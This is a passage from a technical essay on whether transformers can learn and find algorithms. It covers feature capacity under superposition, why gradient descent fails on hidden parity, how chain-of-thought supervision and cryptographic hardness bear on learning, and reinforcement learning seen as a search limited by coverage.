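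The argument doesn't depend on neurons, activation functions or training, so it applies to any network design. It applies even to a network that only reorders its features. Allowing some errors doesn't loosen the limit much either. Adler and Shavit choose a large set of functions, any two of which differ on so many inputs that a network with a moderate number of errors can't count as computing both. Error-correcting codes use the same idea, keeping codewords far enough apart that a few wrong symbols can't turn one into another.

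A layer that connects n neurons to n neurons has n² weights. If each weight has a fixed number of bits, computing m′ ANDs takes at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons, so n neurons can compute at most about n² / log n features. For a layer of 10,000 neurons, which has 100 million weights, the limit is about 7.5 million features. The formula drops constant factors, so the true limit could be several times higher or lower. It is still far more than the 10,000 features that one neuron per feature would allow, but tiny compared with the number of features the same layer could store.

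The much smaller neuron counts in the universal AND problem are consistent with this, because they leave out the weights that read off each AND, and those weights have to store the choice of ANDs. Computing all pairs also takes few bits to specify, because it involves no choice. But a later layer that needs 7 million particular combinations out of trillions does have to specify them.

Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches their limit. Hänni and colleagues assign each input a random set of neurons and rely on overlap between two inputs' sets to combine them. Adler and Shavit instead assign each *output* a small random set of neurons, called an output channel. To compute A AND B, the network sends both inputs to that output's channel. Channels overlap, which causes noise, so the network averages over each channel, re-encodes the results and rounds off the remaining noise.

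Output channels work well when each input takes part in few ANDs, at most about the fourth root of m′, or about 32 for a million outputs. An input that takes part in many more would have to write to too many channels, so the construction goes back to giving that input its own set of neurons. For a million ANDs, the lower bound is about 4,500 neurons and 20 million parameters, and the construction uses about 20,000 neurons and 400 million parameters. These figures again leave out constants and use logarithms to base 2.

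The finished network makes no errors, so any number of these layers can be stacked. But the main construction allows only two features to be active at once. Adler and Shavit can extend it to more, but the network's size then grows exponentially with the number of active features. Two is enough for the Lag system, whose only active features are the first and second symbols. A page of ordinary text needs far more than two, so the construction doesn't show that a language model could get near the limit on the inputs it receives.

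In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimator of the number of features a network computes. Their theorems don't prove this for trained networks. The bound limits what a network of a given size could compute, but it doesn't show how much of that capacity a particular network uses. It applies equally to a trained network and to one with random weights and the same number of parameters.

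### From gates to small networks

An algorithm consists of more than separate ANDs. It has subroutines, such as carrying a digit or matching a bracket, which take several steps in a row. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2 Now with Less Wrong Math*, therefore treat each subroutine as a small neural network with d neurons per layer, and work out how many of them fit into one large network with D neurons per layer. At most z of the small networks may be active on any one input. Up to logarithms, the answer is

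T = D² / (z² d²).

The large network has D² weights in each layer and each small one has d², so the formula means that the small networks together can't have more parameters than the large one. This limit shrinks with the square of the number of small networks active at once.

A large network with 10,000 neurons per layer can fit 1,000 small networks with 10 neurons per layer if each has its own neurons. If the small networks share neurons and only five are active at a time, about 40,000 fit. With 32 active at a time, the formula gives slightly fewer than 1,000, so sharing no longer helps. A language model that needs dozens of subroutines for each token might therefore gain little from superposition, at least in this construction.

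To let small networks share neurons safely, the large network represents each small-network neuron with a group of its own neurons and reads the value by averaging over the group. Two groups from different small networks share at most one neuron. If a group has ten members, a neuron from another small network can therefore change its average by at most a tenth of that neuron's own signal. Larger groups would reduce this noise further, but above a certain size some would have to share more than one neuron. The worked model in *Rotations in Superposition*, a follow-up paper, already uses the largest groups its dimensions allow.

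An earlier sketch of this framework got the effect of depth wrong, and its errors would have grown out of control over several layers. The first layer works because the designer can place the inputs wherever they are needed. But the active small networks leak a little signal into the neurons of the inactive ones. The inactive networks' weights are still part of the large network, so in the next layer they process the leaked signal and pass some of it back to the active networks as noise.

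If all the inactive networks did this without restriction, each layer would multiply the error by about √(Td/D). With 10,000 small networks of the size above, the error would grow by a factor of about 3 per layer and about 100,000 over ten layers. Linsefors and Bushnaq prevent this by requiring that small disturbances have no effect on a small network while it is inactive. ReLU makes this possible because a neuron whose total input is well below zero still outputs 0 when a little noise is added. Noise then passes only through neurons that an active network is also using, and the errors stay smaller than the signal as long as T is well below the limit.

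Part of each subroutine's design has to go toward meeting this requirement. When Linsefors built an example by hand, many practical details that the mathematics had skipped turned out to matter. The analysis also leaves out attention and the *residual stream*, the running total that carries information from layer to layer in a transformer. The dependence on the number of parameters probably holds, because it agrees with the counting argument, but the exact penalty for having many active networks may not hold.

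### What training finds

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks to see which weights training produces for the universal AND problem, which is to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. The main experiment used 100 inputs, exactly three of them active at a time, and 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs. Each input had its own line, and a second layer of weights read the ANDs off the neurons.

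The networks learned to compute the ANDs, but every neuron read all of the inputs, whereas in the method of Hänni and colleagues each neuron reads only a small subset. Each neuron gave each input one of two weights, apparently at random. Typical values were 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

For any two inputs x and y, the neurons then fall into four groups. The table shows what a neuron in each group outputs when no other input is active and the bias is 0.05:

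| Weights for x and y | Share of neurons | Neither active | Only x | Only y | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.1 and 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1: 0.1 and −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2: −0.25 and 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C: −0.25 and −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × (A + C − B1 − B2) | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The combination in the last row computes AND, although no single group does. The second layer averages over each group, which reduces the noise from other active inputs, and then combines the averages. Other combinations give OR, XOR or any other function of two inputs, so the same neurons can be used for all of them, and every neuron contributes to every answer. Training produced this dense arrangement even when Newgas provided enough neurons for each pair to have its own.

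Newgas offers two reasons. Training included *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, which favors spreading a calculation over many neurons. Spreading can also reduce error. Newgas estimates that the variance of the error is proportional to s²/d for the dense circuit and to s/(√d log² m) for the sparse one, so the dense circuit's error should have lower variance when s is smaller than √d / log² m.

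The second reason doesn't explain the main experiment well. With 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and natural logarithms, the threshold is about 1.5, but three inputs were active. The sparse construction isn't sparse at this size, because by its formula each neuron reads about two thirds of the inputs. Newgas says the estimate rests on approximations without rigorous proof, and it may hold in much larger networks. For a network this small, weight decay is the more convincing explanation.

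It is also unclear how much of the result is due to learning in the first layer. When Newgas froze that layer at random values and trained only the second, a similar pattern of readouts appeared, as the theorem about random weights would suggest. Learning the two-valued weights reduced the error only by a constant factor. Although these networks were short of neurons, their second layer had about 10 million weights, or some 2,000 for each pair, so they were far from the limit that Adler and Shavit derived.

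Training stopped finding the circuit when inputs were less sparse. Once ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, some networks, especially those with no more neurons than inputs, learned to output about 0.4 × (x + y) instead. This gives 0.8 when both inputs are active and 0.4 when only one is, which lowers the average error without computing an AND.

Other trained networks look more like the networks theorists design. Adler and Shavit report that their later work found output channels in networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. That combinatorial analysis sorts a network's weights by sign and looks for groups of neurons that two inputs share, without running the network on any data.

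Output channels and Newgas's dense circuit may each suit different tasks. The universal AND problem with 100 inputs has 4,950 ANDs, and each input takes part in 99 of them. By Adler and Shavit's theory, that is far too many for output channels to work, because the limit is about the fourth root of 4,950, or roughly 8. They expect most features in real networks to take part in only a few ANDs. If so, output channels would be the better guide to language models, but the evidence for either design comes from small networks with simple Boolean tasks. Newgas's networks also had only one layer of computation, so they did not test how the dense circuit handles the noise that appears in the second layer when many circuits share neurons.

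### Bits per parameter

The counting argument uses the size of the parameters in bits, and researchers have measured how many bits a trained language model can hold. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented facts and found that the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

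A model with 100 billion parameters would then hold between 200 and 360 billion bits. Specifying one AND out of billions takes a little over 30 bits, so a model that used its whole capacity for ANDs could hold roughly 6 to 11 billion of them. That is at least three million times the number of rules in the universal Lag system. For comparison, Adler and Shavit cite a study that identified about 12 million features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The study's researchers thought the full number was probably orders of magnitude higher.

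The estimate is high, because a real model also uses capacity to store names, dates and vocabulary. It also assumes that training can store logic gates in the weights as densely as memorised strings, which nobody has measured. Even a figure a hundred times smaller would support the second premise. If each input needs only a small fraction of the stored operations, a lack of room for them is unlikely to be what keeps a large language model from superhuman ability.

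However, the counting argument treats both memorised sums and a method for adding as information to store, and the crude answer in Newgas's experiment shows that training can produce something other than the intended gate. This happened even with unusually detailed feedback, since every training example included the correct value of all 4,950 ANDs. A language model learns from the next token, or from a score for the final answer. Neither specifies which of the trillions of possible intermediate features are worth computing, and a gate that is useful only in combination with several others may bring no improvement until the others are in place.

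## Why being able to represent an algorithm does not mean being able to learn it

A learner can fail to find an algorithm even when some setting of its weights would run it. It may have too few examples to distinguish that algorithm from others that also fit them. It may have enough examples but need an infeasible amount of computation to find the algorithm. Or there may be a fast way to find the algorithm, but not by *gradient descent*, the standard way to train a network. Gradient descent repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and for some problems that direction carries almost no information about the right algorithm. More data solves the first problem but not the other two.

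### A hidden parity

Theorists can tell these obstacles apart by studying how hard it is to learn the parity of an unknown subset of bits. Suppose each input is a string of 16 bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits in 8 fixed positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner isn't told which positions these are. It gets random strings with their answers and has to predict the answers for new strings. Representing the solution is easy because it takes seven XOR operations, each of which outputs 1 when its two input bits differ.

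There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 positions out of 16. Any two of these choices agree on exactly half of all strings, so each example rules out about half of the wrong choices that remain. The learner therefore needs very little data to identify the right choice. After 24 examples, the chance that any wrong choice still fits is less than one in a thousand.

A computer can try 12,870 choices almost instantly. If 32 positions out of 64 count, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ choices, and trying them all would take 58 years at a billion a second. But there is a much faster method, which treats every example as an equation. Each position has an unknown that equals 1 if the position counts and 0 if it doesn't. If a string has 1s only in positions 2, 5 and 9 and its answer is 1, then the unknowns for those three positions add up to an odd number. Gaussian elimination, the method taught in schools for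 solving linear equations, can find all 64 unknowns from about 75 examples in roughly 64³, or 260,000, operations, which take a laptop a tiny fraction of a second.

### Why gradient descent gets no signal

Suppose a network has found seven of the eight positions that determine the answer. Its answers are still right exactly half the time, because the missing bit is as likely to change the answer as not. Going from no correct positions to seven doesn't reduce the error, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

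The same holds for networks whose weights don't correspond to any particular choice of positions. For each weight, the gradient depends on the hidden subset only through a correlation. This is the average, over all inputs, of the correct answer (written as +1 or −1) multiplied by how strongly that weight affects the network's output. The candidate parities are all uncorrelated with one another, and no function can correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions, because the squares of its correlations can add up to at most 1 (once the function is scaled to a standard size). With N candidates, the typical correlation is therefore no more than

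1 / √N.

For 8 positions out of 16, this is about 1/113. For 32 out of 64, it is less than a billionth.

A real training set adds random variation. With 100,000 examples, an average typically varies by about 0.003, which is four million times the signal in the 64-bit problem. The examples contain enough information to identify the hidden positions, and Gaussian elimination can extract it by combining examples with one another. Gradient descent instead calculates a separate correction for each example and averages them, so the information is hidden by the random variation.

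*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) reports this experiment with a one-layer transformer and 100,000 strings of 64 bits. When trained only on the answers, the network stopped improving almost immediately and never did better than guessing, and using several layers didn't help.

In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) had already found the same pattern in a transformer the size of BERT-base, an early language model. In each of their problems, half of the positions counted toward the answer. They allowed 300,000 training steps for 16 bits and 2 million for 18. At 32 bits, where there are about 600 million possible choices of positions, the network had learned nothing after more than 2 million steps. When a network did learn, its accuracy became almost perfect soon after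 it rose above chance, as one would expect when a partly correct choice of positions does no better than chance.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorems. Kim and Suzuki prove that gradient descent needs an exponential number of updates, but only if the number of examples is also exponential and an adversary chooses the small errors in the gradient. For a polynomial number of examples, the negative result they contrast with their positive one applies only with more than d¹¹ examples for d bits, or about 7 × 10¹⁹ for 64 bits. Even then, it rules out only short training runs.

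Parity is also much easier to learn when only a few positions affect the answer. If 3 out of 64 do, there are 41,664 possible sets of positions, and transformers learn such problems well. The difficulty comes from having to combine many bits before any combination helps predict the answer.

### What changes when the training data show each step

Now suppose each training example also shows the intermediate XORs. For 8 hidden positions, the chain XORs the bits in pairs to give four tokens, XORs those in pairs to give two more, and ends with the answer. Instead of finding all eight positions at once, the learner only has to find which two of the 16 bits give the first token, out of 120 possible pairs. Later tokens have slightly more candidate pairs because earlier tokens can also be inputs. Over all seven tokens, the learner has to consider 1,211 pairs instead of 12,870 subsets. For 32 positions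 out of 64, the numbers are about 97,000 pairs and 1.8 × 10¹⁸ subsets.

Each correct pair is also easy to tell from the wrong ones. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, XOR becomes multiplication, and a candidate pair can be tested by multiplying its two bits by the token and adding up the products over all examples. With 100,000 examples, the right pair gives a total of 100,000, because every product is 1. A wrong pair typically gives a total of around 300 in magnitude, because its products are as often −1 as 1. Kim and Suzuki prove that a single gradient update is then enough to learn any hidden parity, given slightly more than d² examples.

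Their transformer had unusual help. Its attention depended only on the positions of tokens, and a fixed feed-forward network turned the average of two bits into their XOR, so the transformer only had to learn where to apply that operation. Wies and colleagues gave their larger transformer no such help, and it still learned the 32-bit problem easily once the training data included the steps.

In the simplest version of this training, called *teacher forcing*, the network predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have got them wrong. Kim and Suzuki also tried having the network predict from its own earlier tokens. Its intermediate tokens improved, but its final answer never got better than chance, because the last XOR is useless unless all the earlier ones are right. They fixed this with a filter that switched off later steps until the earlier ones had become informative,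 so the network learned the chain level by level. Training this variant still requires the correct value of every token, to compare with the network's prediction.

### Why transformers resist sensitive functions

Parity is hard for transformers to learn even when every position counts, so there is no subset to find. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a transformer by hand that computes the parity of a whole string, and confirmed that gradient descent couldn't find such a solution in practice. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this by a function's *average sensitivity*, which is the number of input bits that would change the output if flipped, averaged over all inputs. For strings of 100 bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 100 because every flip changes the output. A majority vote has an average sensitivity of about 8,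 since a flip matters only when the vote is close. A function that copies the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1.

Transformers have difficulty with highly sensitive functions such as parity, which changes whenever a single bit flips. Attention averages over its inputs, so flipping one bit in a long string hardly changes the result. The network can amplify this small change with very large weights or with layer normalisation, which magnifies small differences when the numbers it rescales are nearly equal. But the amplification also magnifies the effect of any small error in the weights.

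Hahn and Rofin prove that the problem is unavoidable for long inputs. If someone shifts the weights of a sufficiently wide transformer by a tiny random amount, the average squared change in its output is at least about

average sensitivity / input length.

For parity this ratio is 1 at every input length, which is as bad as always answering 0, halfway between the two possible outputs. For majority the ratio shrinks towards zero as the input grows. Nearly all the settings around the weights that compute parity therefore compute something else, so gradient descent has to find a very small region of weights.

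They then trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. The damage from a small random shift in the weights grew steadily with length for parity, but was orders of magnitude smaller and barely grew for majority and the first bit. When the transformer wrote down the running parity after each bit, the damage stayed small even at around 300 bits. Each token then depends on only two earlier ones, the previous running parity and the next bit, so no single step is sensitive.

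The bias also affects how a transformer fills gaps in its training data. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on part of the table of a random function of 10 bits and used them to fill in the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the original ones. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites later work by Vasudeva and colleagues, who found a similar link between low sensitivity and robust solutions for functions that aren't Boolean. This preference is useful when small changes to the input rarely affect the answer, but harmful when changing one symbol reverses it.

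The theorem holds only as inputs become very long, and it covers encoders, which see the whole input at once, while language models are decoders. It also describes only the region around a solution, not the path training takes, so it makes a failure to learn plausible but doesn't prove it.

### Functions that no efficient method can learn

Parity is hard for some learning methods but not all, since Gaussian elimination can learn it efficiently. In a paper published in 1994, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that other functions are hard for every method if modern cryptography is secure.

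Their argument can use the RSA system, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt it. A circuit of polynomial size can decrypt messages if the secret key is built into it. An attacker can produce unlimited training data by encrypting random messages and pairing each encrypted message with one bit of the original. If an efficient method could learn from these examples to predict that bit for new messages, even slightly better than chance, the attacker could break RSA. So if RSA is secure, no efficient method can learn every circuit of polynomial size from inputs and outputs.

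Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, point out that the hardness applies even to some constant-depth circuits of threshold gates, which compare a weighted sum with a fixed number. These circuits belong to TC0, the class that limits a single forward pass. A function can therefore be shallow enough for one pass and still be impossible to learn efficiently from its answers.

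The theorem concerns the worst case, requiring a learning method to succeed on every circuit of a given size, so one hard family of circuits is enough to rule a method out. Cryptographers designed RSA so that examples would reveal nothing, but most scientific problems were not designed to be hard to learn. A learner may also have more than random examples. If it can choose its own inputs, for instance, the hidden parity becomes trivial to learn, because a string with a single 1 reveals whether that position counts.

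So cryptography rules out a guarantee that training will find every algorithm a transformer can represent, but it doesn't show that training will miss the ones people want. Wies and colleagues say it is still unclear which tasks networks can learn from answers alone and which they can learn only when also trained on the intermediate steps.

RSA also shows why a visible chain of steps matters so much. Decryption raises the encrypted number to a secret power. A common method reads the binary digits of the power in order, squaring a running result at each digit and also multiplying it by the encrypted number whenever the digit is 1. For the power 13, which is 1101 in binary, the running result is the encrypted number raised to the powers 1, 2, 3, 6, 12 and finally 13. Anyone who sees these steps in a single worked example can read the key from the pattern of squarings and multiplications, even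 though millions of finished answers would not reveal it.

Wies and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their learner is a recurrent network, and the chain lists the output of every gate in a circuit for the function. With this chain, the network can learn any function computable in polynomial time, using a polynomial number of examples and updates. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, some of these functions are impossible to learn efficiently without the chain.

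### How much data the two kinds of learning need

Joshi and colleagues compare two ways of learning a rule that generates chains one token at a time, with the same rule used at every step. The learner is given a set of rules that includes the correct one. For each training input, it sees either the whole chain or only the last token. In both cases, the test scores only its final answers.

If the set contains N rules, the number of examples needed is at most

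(2/ε) (ln N + ln(1/δ)),

where ε is the error rate allowed and δ is the chance of an unlucky sample. The length of the chain doesn't appear in the formula, and neither does whether the learner can see it.

A Turing machine with 20 states that reads 0, 1 or blank and writes 0 or 1 has 60 rules, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each rule has 120 possible actions, so there are 120⁶⁰ such machines, or about 10¹²⁵. The natural logarithm of this number is only 287, so about 58,000 examples are enough to find a machine that is right 99% of the time, with 99% confidence. This holds even if the learner sees only the final answers and the machine runs for a billion steps.

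But the learner still has to find a machine that fits those 58,000 examples. The formula assumes that it can, and 10¹²⁵ machines are too many to try one by one. The task is easy if the learner can see the chain, because each token records one step of the machine, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, and so reveals one of the 60 rules. The learner only has to copy these rules into a table. Joshi and colleagues prove that machines of this kind are learnable in polynomial time when the chain is visible.

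For infinite sets of rules, a visible chain can also reduce the number of examples needed for learning. The size of such a set is measured by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs for which the set can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. If the VC dimension is D and the chain has T tokens, the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to D × T when the chain is hidden, and D × log T when it is visible. For 1,000 tokens, log T is about 10 (in base 2). Joshi and colleagues also show that for some sets, learning from hidden chains requires the factor of T.

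In 2022, Colin Wei, Yining Chen and Tengyu Ma studied how much data a transformer needs to learn to imitate a Turing machine. They proved that the number of examples only has to grow polynomially with the machine's number of states, its alphabet size and the logarithm of its running time. This improves on proofs that suitable weights exist, which can rely on weights that no feasible amount of data would identify. But their result assumes that training finds weights that fit the examples well, and doesn't show that gradient descent will.

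Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, work out the number of example chains that a transformer needs when the chains are visible. For L layers, W parameters, an input of T tokens and a chain of T′ tokens, it is proportional to about

L W log((T + T′) W).

They prove that teacher forcing reaches this number and that no other method can do much better on the hardest tasks. The requirement depends very little on length. With 100 layers, 100 billion parameters and a million tokens of input and chain, doubling the number of tokens raises the requirement by less than 2%.

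The requirement is around 400 trillion example chains for this network, before allowing for constants and the desired accuracy. Nobody has that many, yet large models learn useful things. This suggests the tasks people train on are far easier to learn than the hardest ones a transformer can represent, so worst-case theorems can overstate the data needed as well as the computation. Yang and colleagues assume hard attention and exact arithmetic, and leave aside the computation needed to find the weights.

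### Chain length and the difficulty of each step

A very simple model can learn complicated functions if its training data include enough intermediate steps. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves this for linear predictors, which choose each token by adding up weighted values of the earlier ones. A linear predictor can't compute the XOR of two bits in one step, but it can efficiently learn any function that a Turing machine can compute in polynomial time if it is trained on suitable chains of intermediate steps.

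Malach proposes a measure called *length complexity*, the smallest number of tokens a chain needs for a given kind of predictor to produce every step. For the hidden parity with 32 positions out of 64, a linear predictor needs only six tokens, because it can count the 1s in binary. The first token is 1 if at least 32 of the hidden bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. For each later token, the predictor subtracts what the earlier tokens have counted and checks whether the remainder is at least 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. If 21 of the bits are 1, the tokens are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, since 21 is 16 + 4 + 1. The last token is the parity, and the predictor computes every token by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold.

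If the predictor works by XOR instead, the chain can be shorter when each token combines more bits, but each token is then harder to learn:

| Bits combined per token | Tokens in the chain | Candidates for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 2,016 |
| 4 | 11 | 635,376 |
| 8 | 5 | 4.4 billion |
| 32 | 1 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |

The last row shows learning from answers alone. Gradient descent needs computation roughly proportional to the number of candidates, so leaving a few tokens out of a chain can make it unusable for learning even though every remaining token is correct.

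Malach also trained a network with 775 million parameters and no attention to multiply four-digit numbers, using chains that spelled out long multiplication. It got 96.9% of the products exactly right. GPT-4, which is far larger but did not have that training, got 5.3% in a published test. Malach concludes that much of the power of language models comes from predicting tokens one at a time on good data, not from the transformer design. Even a 4-gram model can be Turing complete, and Malach's theorem shows that a very simple model can also learn any efficient program from the right chains.

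### A single neuron that can learn any efficient program

Malach's linear predictor uses different weights for each position in the chain, so a longer chain needs more parameters and more examples. A language model uses the same weights for every token. Joshi and colleagues showed that a single threshold neuron can imitate a circuit while using the same weights for every token, but in their construction the neuron's size grows exponentially with the circuit's depth.

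*The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) removes this exponential growth. At each step, the neuron computes a weighted sum of the most recent values in the sequence, using fixed weights, and appends 1 if the sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise. For a circuit with n inputs and s gates, the neuron needs about ns + s² weights and s² steps. A circuit with 100 inputs and 1,000 gates would take about a million of each, ignoring constants.

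A weight depends only on how far back a value is. If gate C should read gate A, and gate D comes just as far after gate B, then D reads B with the same weight even if it shouldn't. Magen and colleagues avoid this by placing the gates so that no two pairs are the same distance apart, which gives each connection in the circuit its own weight. Positions with this property form a *Sidon set*. For example, the distances between positions 1, 2, 5 and 7 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

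Learning this neuron from complete chains is easy. Each token shows whether the weighted sum at that step was at least zero, which gives one linear inequality for the weights, and standard methods solve large systems of such inequalities quickly. Because the neuron can simulate any Turing machine that runs in polynomial time, one neuron can learn any efficient program from chains that show every step. Magen and colleagues prove that learning from the final answers alone is hard if *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Nearly all of cryptography depends on such functions.

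One experiment trained a single neuron on the activations recorded inside a network that classifies small photographs, using them as chains of intermediate steps. The neuron agreed with the network on about 99% of new images. It learned to classify images only because its training data contained the activations of a network that already could.

### A network built to match any efficient learner

One theorem seems to contradict the evidence that gradient descent can't learn parity from answers. In *On the Universality of Deep Learning* (2020), Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved that if any method can learn a class of functions from examples in polynomial time, some network of polynomial size can learn it by *stochastic* gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example. Gaussian elimination learns parity in polynomial time, so some network can learn parity by stochastic gradient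 descent.

The contradiction disappears because Abbe and Sandon choose the network's structure and starting weights so that it works as a computer with the learning method as its program. The updates write examples into the network's memory, and the network then runs the method on them. For parity, it could run Gaussian elimination. Each update must use a single example, because averaging over many would blur what the network has to store. Wies and colleagues note that the hardness of parity applies to gradient descent that averages over all the data, and that avoiding it requires complex, non-random starting weights.

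Ordinary training begins with random weights, which contain no such program, and averages over large batches of examples. So the theorem shows what gradient descent could do if someone who already knew a suitable learning method built it into the network. It also doesn't provide a way around cryptography, because if no efficient method exists, nobody can build one in.

*Pretraining*, the initial training on a large body of text, leaves a language model with weights that are far from random. A model trained on text about Gaussian elimination might solve the 64-bit parity problem without changing any weights, by treating the examples in its context window as equations, as a person who knew the method would. The failure of gradient descent on parity therefore doesn't mean that a system trained by gradient descent can never solve parity. But the model would be using a method that people had already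 discovered and written about.

### Who supplies the steps

The positive results about chains all assume that someone provides correct steps for the training problems. Magen and colleagues say these steps usually come from solutions written by people or generated by a more capable model. Developers can also record the steps of a known program as it runs. In each case, a person, model or program already uses the method that the learner is supposed to acquire.

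Malach concludes from his theorem that if some computer program could achieve artificial general intelligence, then a simple next-token predictor trained on suitable data could in theory achieve it too. But the suitable data are records of that program's steps, so whoever produced them would already have the program. Malach acknowledges that learning is still difficult and that such records may be hard or impossible to get.

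Human solutions leave out steps, and the table of chain lengths gives an idea of how much that matters. If the learner has to fill each gap by finding a combination of bits on its own, the number of candidates rises about 300-fold when the gap grows from 2 bits to 4, and another 7,000-fold when it grows from 4 to 8. Extra computation can therefore fill small gaps, but on a problem like parity, the largest gap it can fill grows very slowly. Problems with partial credit would be easier, since the learner could find the pieces of a missing step one at a time.

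Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small, fixed number of intermediate steps would give an advantage similar to the full chain. If so, people might need to supply only a few steps for a model to learn a long computation. But people can't supply even those for a method that nobody has found. The model has to write the chains itself, perhaps with only a score for the final answer to identify which ones are worth imitating.

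## Reinforcement learning as a search over algorithms

The argument's third premise is that training searches through the algorithms a transformer could run. A search can cover every algorithm and still be useless in practice, because it may take too long to reach a good one.

### Levin search

Levin's universal search, which Li and Wang's transformer could simulate, dates from 1973. It runs all programs side by side and gives the shorter ones more time. A program of l bits gets a share of 2^(−l), so a 10-bit program gets about one step in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one in a million. Whenever a program outputs an answer, the search checks it and stops if the answer is right. If some program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, including the check, the search takes at most about

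2^l × t

steps. The 2^l is the constant factor by which Levin search is slower than the best program. For a program of 100 bits, about as long as twelve characters of text, it is about 10³⁰. Even if that program takes only a thousand steps to run, a supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need 40 million years to find it.

Levin search is fast when the right program comes early. If a different programming language could express the same program in 20 bits, the constant would fall to about a million, and the supercomputer would finish in a nanosecond. Both languages are Turing complete, so they can express the same computations. Changing the language only changes the order in which the search reaches them.

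If we guess programs at random and pick the right one with probability q, we need about 1/q guesses. Levin search in effect sets q to 2^(−l), where l is the program's length in bits. A language model gives some probability to every method it could write out as a chain of thought, and reinforcement learning starts its search from those probabilities. We therefore learn little from the claim that reinforcement learning searches all algorithms unless we know how probable the right ones are at the start.

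### One round of reinforcement learning

An *outcome reward* scores only the final answer. In GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, the model writes several chains of thought for the same problem. Suppose it writes eight, and two end in the right answer. Those two score 1 and the other six score 0, so the average is 0.25. Each of the two is 0.75 above the average, and each of the other six is 0.25 below it. GRPO rescales these differences, and training then makes every token in the two successful chains more probable and every token in the other six less probable, in proportion to the rescaled differences.

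If all eight chains are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a chain is right, the score doesn't show which tokens helped, so a pointless detour gets the same increase in probability as the key idea. Over many correct chains, useful steps are reinforced more than useless ones because they appear more often, but a model that rarely succeeds has few correct chains to learn from.

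How often it succeeds depends strongly on where it starts. Suppose a solution takes ten choices, and a single wrong choice spoils the answer:

| Probability of making each choice correctly | Chance of a correct chain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.3 | 1 in 170,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 9 |

If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability 0.8, a group of eight chains contains a correct one about 60% of the time. If that probability is 0.1 and each chain is a thousand tokens long, the model would have to write about ten trillion tokens to expect one correct chain.

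This is a good argument for premise 4. If a larger model makes each choice correctly with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, correct chains of 10 choices become about 110 times as common, and reinforcement learning can go from almost no signal to plenty. But longer problems cancel the gain. With 100 choices at 0.8 each, only about one chain in five billion is correct.

### Coverage

*Coverage* is how much probability a model gives to good answers before reinforcement learning begins. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it by comparing this *base model* with the best model that training could produce. For each possible response, they divide its probability under the best model by its probability under the base model. The largest of these ratios is the coverage coefficient, so a high coefficient means poor coverage.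 If the best model would write a certain proof half the time and the base model writes it once in a million attempts, the coefficient is at least 500,000. The coefficient is roughly the number of responses someone would have to draw from the base model to get a good one.

Foster and colleagues separately count how many responses a method samples from the model and how many it checks. Clever exploration can greatly reduce the number of checks. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, samples many responses but checks one only when it differs enough from those already checked. The number of checks then doesn't depend on coverage, which would help if each check were a slow proof or an expensive experiment.

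The number of samples is harder to reduce. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, it can't be much smaller than the coverage coefficient unless the method checks at least an eighth of all possible responses. In their hard example, only one hidden response earns the reward. A method can sample from the base model until that response appears, or it can try altered versions of the model until one makes that response likely. But the number of versions needed grows exponentially with the number of features the model uses.

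The theorem also includes a term for the penalty that developers often impose on a model for drifting from the base model. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the strength of the penalty is β, the best model can't make any response more than e^(1/β) times as probable as it was in the base model. At β = 0.1 this limit is about 22,000, so a response that the base model gives once in ten billion attempts could rise to at most about two in a million. With such a penalty, reinforcement learning can't make a very rare response common, however long it runs, unless developers reset the model from which they measure drift.

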